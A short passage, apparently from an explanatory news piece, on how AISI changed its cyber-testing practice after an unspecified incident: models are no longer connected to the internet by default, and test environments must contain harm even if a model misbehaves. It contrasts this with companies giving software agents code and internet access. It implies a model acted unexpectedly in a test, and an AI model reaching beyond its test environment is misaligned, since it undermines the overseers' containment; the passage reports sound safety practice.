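AISI's response to the incident nevertheless follows their advice. It no longer connects models to the internet by default in its cyber tests, and it says a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. A testing institute gives up fairly little by cutting off access, but a company that wants an AI agent to maintain its software has to let the agent change the code and often reach the internet.
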